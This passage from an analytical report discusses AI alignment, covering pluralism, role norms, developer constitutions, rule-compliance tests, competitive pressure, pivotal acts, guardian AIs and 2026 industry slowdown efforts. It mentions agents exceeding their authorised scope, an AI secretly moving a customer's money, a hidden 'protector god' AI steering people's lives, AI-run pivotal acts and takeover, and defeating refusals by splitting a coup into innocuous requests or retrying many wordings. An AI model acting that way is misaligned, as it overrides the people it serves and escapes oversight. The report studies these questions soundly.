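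Mushkani separates "outcome pluralism", in which a system produces a variety of answers, from "procedural pluralism", in which the people affected have a say over the categories, the evidence and later changes. His examples come from urban AI projects in which he took part. In one, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to train a model that draws public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and safety. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The trained model's images were more popular than the original model's, but people often had no preference. They could have disagreed, the images could have shown too little to judge by, or the answer could have depended on who was using the space. Training on pairs of winners and losers cannot record any of these reasons.

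In another project, 12 people rated 60 places on 20 streets for how inclusive they were. The researchers trained a model on the ratings and applied it to about 45,000 street images. The model could rate a street outside those 20 as unwelcoming even though the people who live there never had a chance to say what "inclusive" should mean.

The three projects illustrate how flattening happens but can't show how common it is, and Mushkani doesn't claim otherwise. He accepts that every AI system has to simplify, and thinks this is acceptable if the designers limit the system's uses, give their reasons, record dissent and let people appeal. The warehouse owners lost much the same protections when the AI cleared their site overnight, and better answers from the model would not have provided those protections.

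### Doing the job properly

A third approach is to have an AI follow the norms of a role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues criticise the idea that an AI should satisfy people's preferences, whether those of one user or of all humanity. They argue that preferences leave out much of what we mean by values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They propose that each AI meet standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role negotiate those standards.

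If the agent that booked the gym class had followed the norms of a good secretary, it might have rung the gym, joined the waiting list or asked whether anyone wanted to swap, but it wouldn't have cancelled strangers' bookings. A secretary can know not to do that without a theory of the good or an estimate of how much each person would enjoy the class.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) defend a similar idea in a paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They say much alignment work assumes that rational people would all reach the same moral view if they could talk for long enough, and they doubt this. CEV also looks for such agreement. Leibo and colleagues expect disagreement to last and want AI systems to help people live with it. They think an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting, let communities adapt it, and keep adjusting as norms change. They also want several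 overlapping authorities in charge instead of one.

Heitzig and Potham reach a similar result in a different way. They expect their AI to follow norms that help people reach their goals, because people plan on the assumption that others will follow those norms. For example, if everyone keeps to the left on a staircase, a robot that walks up the right gets in the way.

But local norms can be unjust. Suppose an AI works as a bank clerk in a town where, by custom, a married woman needs her husband's permission to take money out of her own account. If it follows the norms of bank clerks in that town, it will turn away a woman who comes without permission. It may even make the custom harsher, because an AI that applied the rule perfectly would never make the exceptions that some human clerks would have made.

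Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the wives have a stake in the clerk's role and never agreed to this norm. That is a good reason not to count the custom as binding. But if the town's men refuse to negotiate, somebody has to work out what everyone would have agreed to under fair conditions. That again requires choosing a procedure, with all the difficulties of CEV. Leibo and colleagues can point to the overlapping authorities. National law may give the woman a right to her money, and the bank may have rules of its own. This helps her only if the law, the bank or the town sides with her against her husband.

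The AI also has options that fall between enforcing the custom and overthrowing it. It could refuse to handle the husband's permission slip, tell the woman which bank in the next town would serve her, or tell the manager that it won't apply the rule. If human clerks are still available, a refusal leaves the town roughly as it would have been without the AI, so the AI hasn't imposed anything on anyone. Secretly transferring the money would go further, and might still be right if she needed it to escape a violent husband. The norms of the role can't settle when to take that step, because they include the one she is trying to escape, so the AI, or whoever wrote its rules, needs a moral standard from outside the role.

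### If the operators want to seize power

The standard matters most when the people giving the orders want to take over. Coups have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 99% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the plotters can use 1,000 copies of one AI instead, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that they all go along could be close to 99%.

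Anthropic addresses this danger in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company notes that people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to act as one of those "many hands" and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. One of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions is on helping any person or group gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. To judge whether a gain in power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

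OpenAI sets out similar principles in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the late-2025 version, OpenAI says humanity should control how people use and shape AI. It promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or weaken civic participation. It also tells its models not to pursue aims of their own, including making money for OpenAI.

By our definition, an AI that refuses its operators is less aligned with them. This counts in favour of such refusals, because an AI that perfectly serves whoever controls it looks much less attractive when we consider that people with harmful aims might control it.

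The main weakness of these rules is that the developer wrote them and can change them. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to take part in a seizure of power, but also not to deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee and correct it. The second request makes sense while we can't be sure that an AI's judgement is sound. But a group that took control of the company could try to train a version of the model without the rule against seizing power. That rule protects the public from customers, and from employees who can't retrain the model, much better than it protects them from the company's leaders. To restrain those leaders, someone outside the company would need a way to check what they train the model to do.

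A coup can also be hard to recognise from a single request. A minister's aide might ask separately for a draft emergency decree, a list of officers due for promotion and a timetable of television broadcasts, all of which are ordinary work. The same problem arose earlier in this report, when someone divided a profit-maximising plan among a thousand restrained AIs.

### Disagreement and acting unasked

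On most disputed questions, both companies favour something like Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism on request. Anthropic asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum and generally keep its opinions on the most heated issues to itself. Where moral traditions conflict, it wants Claude to favour cooperation, compromise and terms that very different people could accept, and to respect existing boundaries and ways of life. OpenAI tells its models to have no agenda and to explain the strongest arguments for each significant view. A user can still ask either company's models for a one-sided essay. Neither company wants false balance where the evidence is clear.

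Anthropic and OpenAI are more cautious about models that intervene without being asked. Anthropic gives Claude a special responsibility not to cause harm itself, but says the norms of its role should limit how far it goes to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to deal with. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to practically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. OpenAI tells its models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, but it also wants a model that notices a dangerous situation to try to prevent imminent physical harm, even if nobody has asked it to.

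MacAskill and Davidson, in *The importance of AI character*, say that these two documents have drawn attention to whether AI systems should be "obedient" or "ethical". They want developers to go further towards "ethical". Davidson and MacAskill (2026) begin *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* with a lorry driver who stops to help at a car crash, although it will delay him. They also describe a delivery driver who knocks on an elderly resident's door because the post has been piling up, and an employee of a social media company who tells its leaders about bullying on their platform. We admire such people, and Davidson and MacAskill think we should sometimes want the same behaviour from AI.

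Forethought's proposal is fairly modest. An AI would sometimes take the initiative to benefit people other than its user, even if this made it slightly less helpful, but it wouldn't try to promote the good in everything it did. Forethought takes seriously the danger that such drives could make an AI more likely to seize control, so its essay, *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, favours virtues and rules of thumb that depend on the situation over goals that apply everywhere.

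The lorry driver shows why. He stops when he comes across a crash, and drives on once the ambulance has arrived. If he aimed to minimise deaths on the road, he would have a reason to patrol the motorways, slash the tyres of bad drivers and take over the transport ministry. That goal is scope-sensitive, and it would turn a helpful AI into a global optimiser. The virtue of stopping to help gives him no reason to do these things, though a system that watches millions of conversations at once will come across far more occasions to help than any lorry driver.

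Davidson and MacAskill would limit these drives to uncontroversial ones and have companies be highly transparent about them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill described this as a middle path that doesn't promote one particular moral view. The limit should stop an AI run by campaigners on either side of the abortion debate from acting on its own initiative. It also means the AI will do little for victims whom most people overlook. Two hundred years ago, for example, helping a slave to escape was highly controversial.

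Raising a concern is much easier to defend than acting on it. Suppose an AI is doing a factory's accounts and finds that the factory has been paying someone to dump waste in a river. It could tell the accountant, refuse to disguise the payments, or write to the factory's directors or the police. The employee in Davidson and MacAskill's example went to the company's leaders, and both developers' rules allow an AI to raise concerns with the people it works for. If the AI has misread the accounts and goes to the police, it may ruin innocent people, and its many copies could make the same mistake in many factories. But if it tells only the accountant, and the accountant arranged the dumping, nobody else will find out.

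For now, models may err towards saying too little. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* reports an informal test in which leading AIs answered a set of example questions and pointed out ethical considerations less often than the writer would have liked. He wanted them to mention such points without pressing them. He was one person judging by his own standards, and other users might have found the extra advice annoying.

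Users could also choose how much moral guidance they get. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, but recognise that this could become paternalism. They contrast "consented guidance", in which someone authorises an AI to help them live up to their own longer-term aims, with "technocratic imposition", in which others set those aims for them. Jim might ask an AI to remind him about Mozart whenever he turns on the television. If the company had decided on its own that he should watch less, he would have a complaint. But user consent doesn't cover everyone, including the people downstream from the factory, who need help because its owners would never ask an AI to provide it.

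### Do models follow the rules?

Written rules are of little use if models don't follow them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the written rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They divided the rules into 118 statements and used an AI to write 20 test questions for each, 2,360 in all. AI models, run separately, then judged whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, each developer's own model judged whether answers from that developer's models followed the developer's rules. Passing this test seems the least that could be expected of a company.

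Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than it did on average, but OpenAI's models were generally better than others at refusing without lecturing and at presenting varied political opinions.

These figures don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included questions that made compliance difficult. The three documents also make different demands, so the ranking isn't a fair comparison. The judges made mistakes too. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, models should offer only general advice and admit that they lack expertise. When models responded to an emergency by explaining how to give CPR, the judges marked them as breaking the rule, although the advice could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame this partly on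 the rule's wording, which suggests that it is hard to write down exactly how an AI should help strangers.

The models are now old, and Anthropic has replaced the 2023 constitution that the researchers used. Newer models may follow the newer rules more closely, but the agents that went beyond their authorised scope in 2026 show that compliance is still unreliable.

An occasional lapse matters little for a rule about keeping refusals short, but a great deal for a rule against helping with a coup. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a coup and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 different wordings has about a 92% chance of getting help at least once. A developer can make this harder by watching for repeated attempts and closing the account, but that gives no protection if the person asking runs the developer.

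## Would restraint survive competition and emergencies?

Even if every leading company trains its models to respect other people's boundaries, and the models reliably do so, someone else can still build an AI that doesn't. If the restrained AIs hold back, the unrestrained one may decide the future, or competition between many unrestrained AIs may produce a future that nobody chose. An advocate of optimisation can argue that restraint just lets somebody worse win.

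### Moloch and the Gardener

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the best-known case for putting a single power in charge. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition in which people give up something they value for an advantage, then lose the advantage once everyone else does the same.

In one of his examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. Each farm loses $1,000 a month if nobody has a filter and pays only $300 if everyone has one. But a farmer who buys a filter pays $300 to save herself $1, so no selfish farmer buys one.

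Alexander lists four things that have kept competition from consuming everything people value. Resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have limits, companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Minds that can copy themselves could fill any amount of empty space, machines don't need rest, and a company that needs neither human workers nor human customers has no reason to please humans. Coordination works only while the people coordinating have most of the force. A country that opted out of the race would still have to compete with countries that hadn't.

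He concludes that we need a "Gardener" over the whole universe, an AI that optimises for human values and can permanently suppress its rivals. This would be both a singleton and a global optimiser. But his examples support only part of that conclusion. The farmers need someone to make every farm use a filter, but that person doesn't need to decide how the farmers raise their children.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people care even slightly about others. In our example, suppose a rule requires filters, and reporting a farm that cheats costs $20. A completely selfish neighbour would gain only $1 by reporting it, so she wouldn't do it. If she weighed everyone else's interests at 5% of her own, reporting would be worth about $36 to her, even after counting what the cheat would have to pay. She still wouldn't buy a filter voluntarily, because that would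 be worth only about $51 to her, but her mild concern for others would be enough to keep the rule working.

In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), Carlsmith worries about the thinking that leads to the Gardener. "Yang" is his word for active control, as opposed to letting things be. Alexander admits that giving one ruler complete control risks another Stalin, while having no central authority leaves us in every trap that competition creates. He calls this a hard trade-off but, as Carlsmith notes, chooses the Gardener.

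If we picture the world as agents with different values competing for power, our only objection to an AI that seizes the universe is that it has the wrong values, since we wanted the universe too. Carlsmith thinks this picture makes it harder to see what people have learned from dictatorships, including the importance of individual rights and checks on power. People also usually object to central planning because planners are ignorant and weak, and may think the objection disappears once a superintelligence does the planning. Carlsmith does support some control. He thinks it should be illegal to build biological weapons in a basement, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, we should follow it.

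Some readers of Alexander's essay pointed out that real dictators haven't escaped competition, because they have to keep their generals and officials loyal. An AI with its own robots wouldn't need generals or officials, so it could ignore competitive pressure more easily than any dictator, but nobody could restrain it by refusing to cooperate.

### When good values are a handicap

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks Alexander treats as one. In a race like the one on the lake, everyone ends up worse off, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. The harder problem is that some values may put the people who hold them at a disadvantage, and rivals who benefit from this have no reason to agree to stop competing.

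Suppose a utilitarian competes with an AI that maximises paperclips. Both need resources first, so the utilitarian can copy the AI's strategy for getting them and then use them differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the "strategy-stealing assumption". Carlsmith lists several ways it could fail. The utilitarian may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile humans to protect, or may stop to ask whether a plan is right while the AI carries on.

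Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that values only growth. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would agree to a deal that avoided this waste, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies.

Restraint could be a handicap of the same kind, since a restrained AI deliberately leaves resources alone. But Carlsmith admits that he chose locusts to make the problem as hard as possible. We also can't rank competitors on one scale, because a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. He also thinks a universe of locusts might contain some things we value, such as consciousness, if every sufficiently intelligent agent is conscious. He still finds it plausible that such a universe would be terrible. He concludes that the best futures probably require people to stop locusts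 from arising, even though the controls needed could bring tyranny or stagnation.

### A difference of one percentage point

Even a small handicap can matter if it lasts. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One grows by 10% a year, and the other, which expands more carefully, grows by 9%.

| Years | Faster group's growth | Slower group's growth | Slower group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
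| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 2.4 times | 48% |
| 100 | 13,781 times | 5,529 times | 29% |
| 500 | 5 × 10²⁰ times | 5 × 10¹⁸ times | 1% |

After *t* years, the slower group's share is 1.09ᵗ/(1.09ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ). It falls towards zero even though the group gets richer every year. But this conclusion depends on several assumptions that may be false.

- **Property may be secure.** After 500 years, the slower group has five billion billion times what it started with. If nobody can take this away, its members may not mind that others have more.
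- **Growth may have limits.** A group that started with one galaxy and grew by 10% a year would need all 20 billion reachable galaxies within about 250 years, although light takes roughly 100,000 years just to cross the Milky Way. If growth stopped after a century and each group kept what it had, the slower one would have 29% permanently.
- **Defence may be cheaper than attack.** Suppose an attacker has to spend three times as much as a defender to win, and both groups can spend everything they have. The slower group is safe while it has at least a quarter of the total, which is about 120 years. If an attacker has to spend 100 times as much, it is safe for about 500 years.

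One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and guessed that ignoring locusts altogether would therefore lose around 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised that people are so confident about how wars in space would go.

In the model, a temporary pause would reduce the careful group's share only while it lasted, unlike permanent restraint. If the group stopped growing for ten years and then matched its rival's 10% annual growth, its share would fall to about 28%, roughly the same as after a century of growing one percentage point more slowly. In AI development, however, companies use their best models to build better ones, so a lead might keep growing and even a short pause could leave a company further and further behind.

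### Pivotal acts

Under the growth model, people have centuries to react, but an AI that could destroy civilisation might appear much sooner. Yudkowsky has argued that somebody will therefore need to carry out a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that burns all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate this and gives it as a slight overestimate of the power needed.

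An AI's operators might intend to use it only to destroy some chips, but Carlsmith asks what else an AI that powerful could do. People everywhere else would have to trust the operators to stop there. Soares wants such a group to hand the long-term future to everyone afterwards, but nobody could force it to do so.

A pivotal act is easier to justify if the world is what Bostrom calls "vulnerable". In a vulnerable world, technology will eventually cause a catastrophe unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy everything if they could. Preventing a catastrophe in such a world is much more like defending people from an attack than changing their preferences to suit the AI's operators.

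The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act does harm. If a company intends to shut down its rivals by force, the rivals have a reason to hide their work, hurry and strike first. He thinks a company with an AI powerful enough to do this could instead use it to show governments and the public the danger, and let them act. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would act competently or in time. But by 2023 he too wanted them to act, and called for an international agreement to shut down the largest training runs, backed by force if necessary.

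Another danger is that somebody will act when there is no emergency. Suppose ten companies could each carry out a pivotal act, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that an emergency justifies it. The chance that at least one acts by mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse".

If six of the ten companies had to agree, the chance of a mistake would fall below 1 in 300,000. And if each company had an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency, at least six would recognise it about 97% of the time. But these figures assume that the companies judge independently, when in fact they would be looking at similar evidence. Some might also vote against acting because they expected to win the race, and there might be no time to vote.

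### Guardians

We could build one AI in advance to prevent disasters and do little else. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would stop people from developing dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to create a better AI. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes two other guardian AIs as scenarios to consider, without recommending either.

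| Guardian | What it does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Nanny** | Prevents dangerous technologies, and also works to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | It hands over to a better AI within 200 years |
| **Gatekeeper** | Interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence | Never |
| **Protector god** | Secretly makes people happier, while letting them feel in control of their lives | Never |

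Tegmark's protector god shows that an AI can seem restrained while optimising the whole world. It aims at human happiness, and it hides because being noticed would spoil the effect. Tegmark imagines it hiding so well that many people doubt it exists, and people can't refuse or reverse help they don't know about. Like the AI that topped up your savings, it could decide how your life goes without your noticing.

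The gatekeeper has the narrowest task, but it would make the decision to block superintelligence permanent. If people in the twenty-fourth century learned to build a safe superintelligence that could cure every disease, the gatekeeper would still stop them. Goertzel avoids this by giving his Nanny a time limit. He also wants it to have a strong inhibition against actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. But its task is much wider, and an AI responsible for ending scarcity would have a reason to reorganise most of the economy.

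Any guardian would need to be stronger than everyone it might have to stop, and to watch closely enough to find a secret project. More surveillance would nearly always reduce the chance of missing one. If inspecting every data centre leaves a 1% chance, inspecting every home computer as well might reduce it to 0.5%, and reading everyone's messages might reduce it to 0.4%. A guardian trying to minimise the risk would do all three. Its designers would therefore have to decide how much risk to accept and forbid any surveillance beyond what that requires.

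A guardian with such a limit could count as restrained in what it does, because it would keep to its assigned task. But like the guards on the spacecraft, it would still dominate people unless they could change its instructions or switch it off. If people had that power, would-be dictators could try to capture it. Requiring many countries to agree before anyone could change the guardian's instructions would make this harder, but it would make the guardian's mistakes just as hard to correct.

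### Shared law

Hanson thinks we should worry less about which values win and more about keeping the peace. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that if you were choosing a country to retire to, you would care more about low prices, people you liked, and protection from theft and violence than about how its people answered surveys about their values. He thinks we should judge a future full of highly capable robots the same way. If the robots respected our property, even a modest retirement income could buy us a comfortable life in such a rich universe. This is an optimistic view of what a 1% share of the total would be worth.

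Hanson argues that robots might respect our property because they could use the same law with us as among themselves, so a robot that ignored our property rights might weaken its own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that people have learned to live peacefully with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, and only need strangers to be similar enough to use the same methods.

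But powerful groups have often followed a law among themselves and denied its protection to others. European settlers in North America could enforce contracts against each other in court while their governments broke treaties with the people already living there. Another commenter on Hanson's essay says that fair markets have existed only where people prevented elites from cheating, so a reliable law would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power. Hanson's proposal therefore depends on a balance of power that the law can't create by itself.

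*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes a different objection. It agrees that it hardly matters whether your neighbour prefers croquet to sex, but argues that an AI that wanted you to be happy would in principle be far better than one you had to trade with. That holds if we can build such an AI. If we can't be sure of its values, a law protecting us from it is still useful, just as people who marry for love can still be glad that assault is illegal.

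### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to maintain a balance of power by changing which technologies people develop first. In a 2023 essay he argued for speeding up defensive technologies, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He thinks people can live in peace without a powerful ruler where they can easily defend themselves, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

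In the growth model, this would mean that attackers need 100 times the defenders' resources instead of 3 times. Stronger defence protects people with many different values and doesn't require anyone to choose the right ruler. But a defence that works against armies may not prevent a disaster that takes only one successful attack. Suppose 1,000 groups could each release an engineered plague, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year. A defence that stops 90% of attacks would still leave about a 63% chance of at least one success within a century. Lowering that chance to about 1% would require stopping 99.9% of attacks.

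As well as defence, Buterin suggested in 2025 making AI chips that run only if several international bodies approve them every week. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's supply of AI computing power for a year or two. Each approval would cover every chip, so no body could switch off its rivals' computers and leave its own running. This could do much of what Yudkowsky wanted from burning the GPUs, but it would be reversible, and nobody could use it to take over. However, the mechanism would have to be in place before the emergency, and chips without it would keep running.

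### Slowing down together

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to ask for something similar, which gives some evidence about whether coordination can replace unilateral action. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon be largely automated, and that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development.

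Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when everyone slows down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the companies had not formally agreed to slow down. A yellow flag works because officials punish drivers who ignore it, and the AI industry had no such officials.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. On 29 September they signed an accord at the White House. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

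| What happened in 2026 | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| 1,171 employees ask for ways to slow development | No, it is a request |
| The four biggest companies endorse a slower pace | No, these are public statements |
| Companies sign the White House accord | No, it is voluntary |
| Anthropic delays training a model | No, Anthropic can end the delay when it likes |
| OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a shared limit | No, other companies would have to agree |
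| Amodei proposes federal rules | Only if Congress passes them |

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republished an Axios report. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, but the companies expect AI to advance quickly, so slow coordination may not be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the slow-moving talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, to warn that AI is moving much faster than the institutions that would have to govern it.

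Anthropic's six-week pause is a small counterexample to the view that competing companies can't slow down alone. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and that Amodei promised a longer delay if the safeguards weren't good enough by January. But smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress. This doesn't show whether a company would accept a two-year delay while its rivals carried on.

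Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures will be enough. He wants a law that requires independent testing, puts outside evaluators inside the companies and lets a regulator block dangerous models. According to the article's Chinese version, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, he also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait each time, a company that would otherwise produce a new generation every six months would produce about five in four years instead of eight. A company that waited alone would fall further behind with each generation, like the group that grew by 9%, but none would lose its place if they all had to wait.

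OpenAI's proposal relies on a shared measurement. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) explains that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on a limit for "perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Companies would not go below the agreed score until they could monitor their models well enough. But Pachocki concedes that a model can become more capable through better reasoning without its score changing. If the score became a limit, companies would have a strong reason to look for such improvements, as Goodhart's law predicts. Companies also calculate perplexity differently, so each would need a way to check the others' figures.

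In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed linking pauses to specific evidence. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause, other developers would pause related work, and they would all resume only after meeting agreed safety standards. The scheme could start with voluntary pauses, move on to agreements between companies and a shared auditor, and end with a legal requirement. By the end of 2026, the companies had made voluntary promises and called for laws, but they hadn't made a binding agreement with each other to pause.

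AI companies may need a government's help even to agree to slow down together. As UA.News notes, such an agreement could break the laws against cartels, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. The head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down at all.

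A law that covers only the biggest companies could also leave out the developers most likely to ignore an agreement. Ya Libnan reports that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Amodei wants his rules to cover only the most powerful models and those close to them, and would let regulators set the threshold. If they set it too high, the restrained companies will still face unrestrained rivals, but covering everyone would require regulators to inspect far more people's computers.
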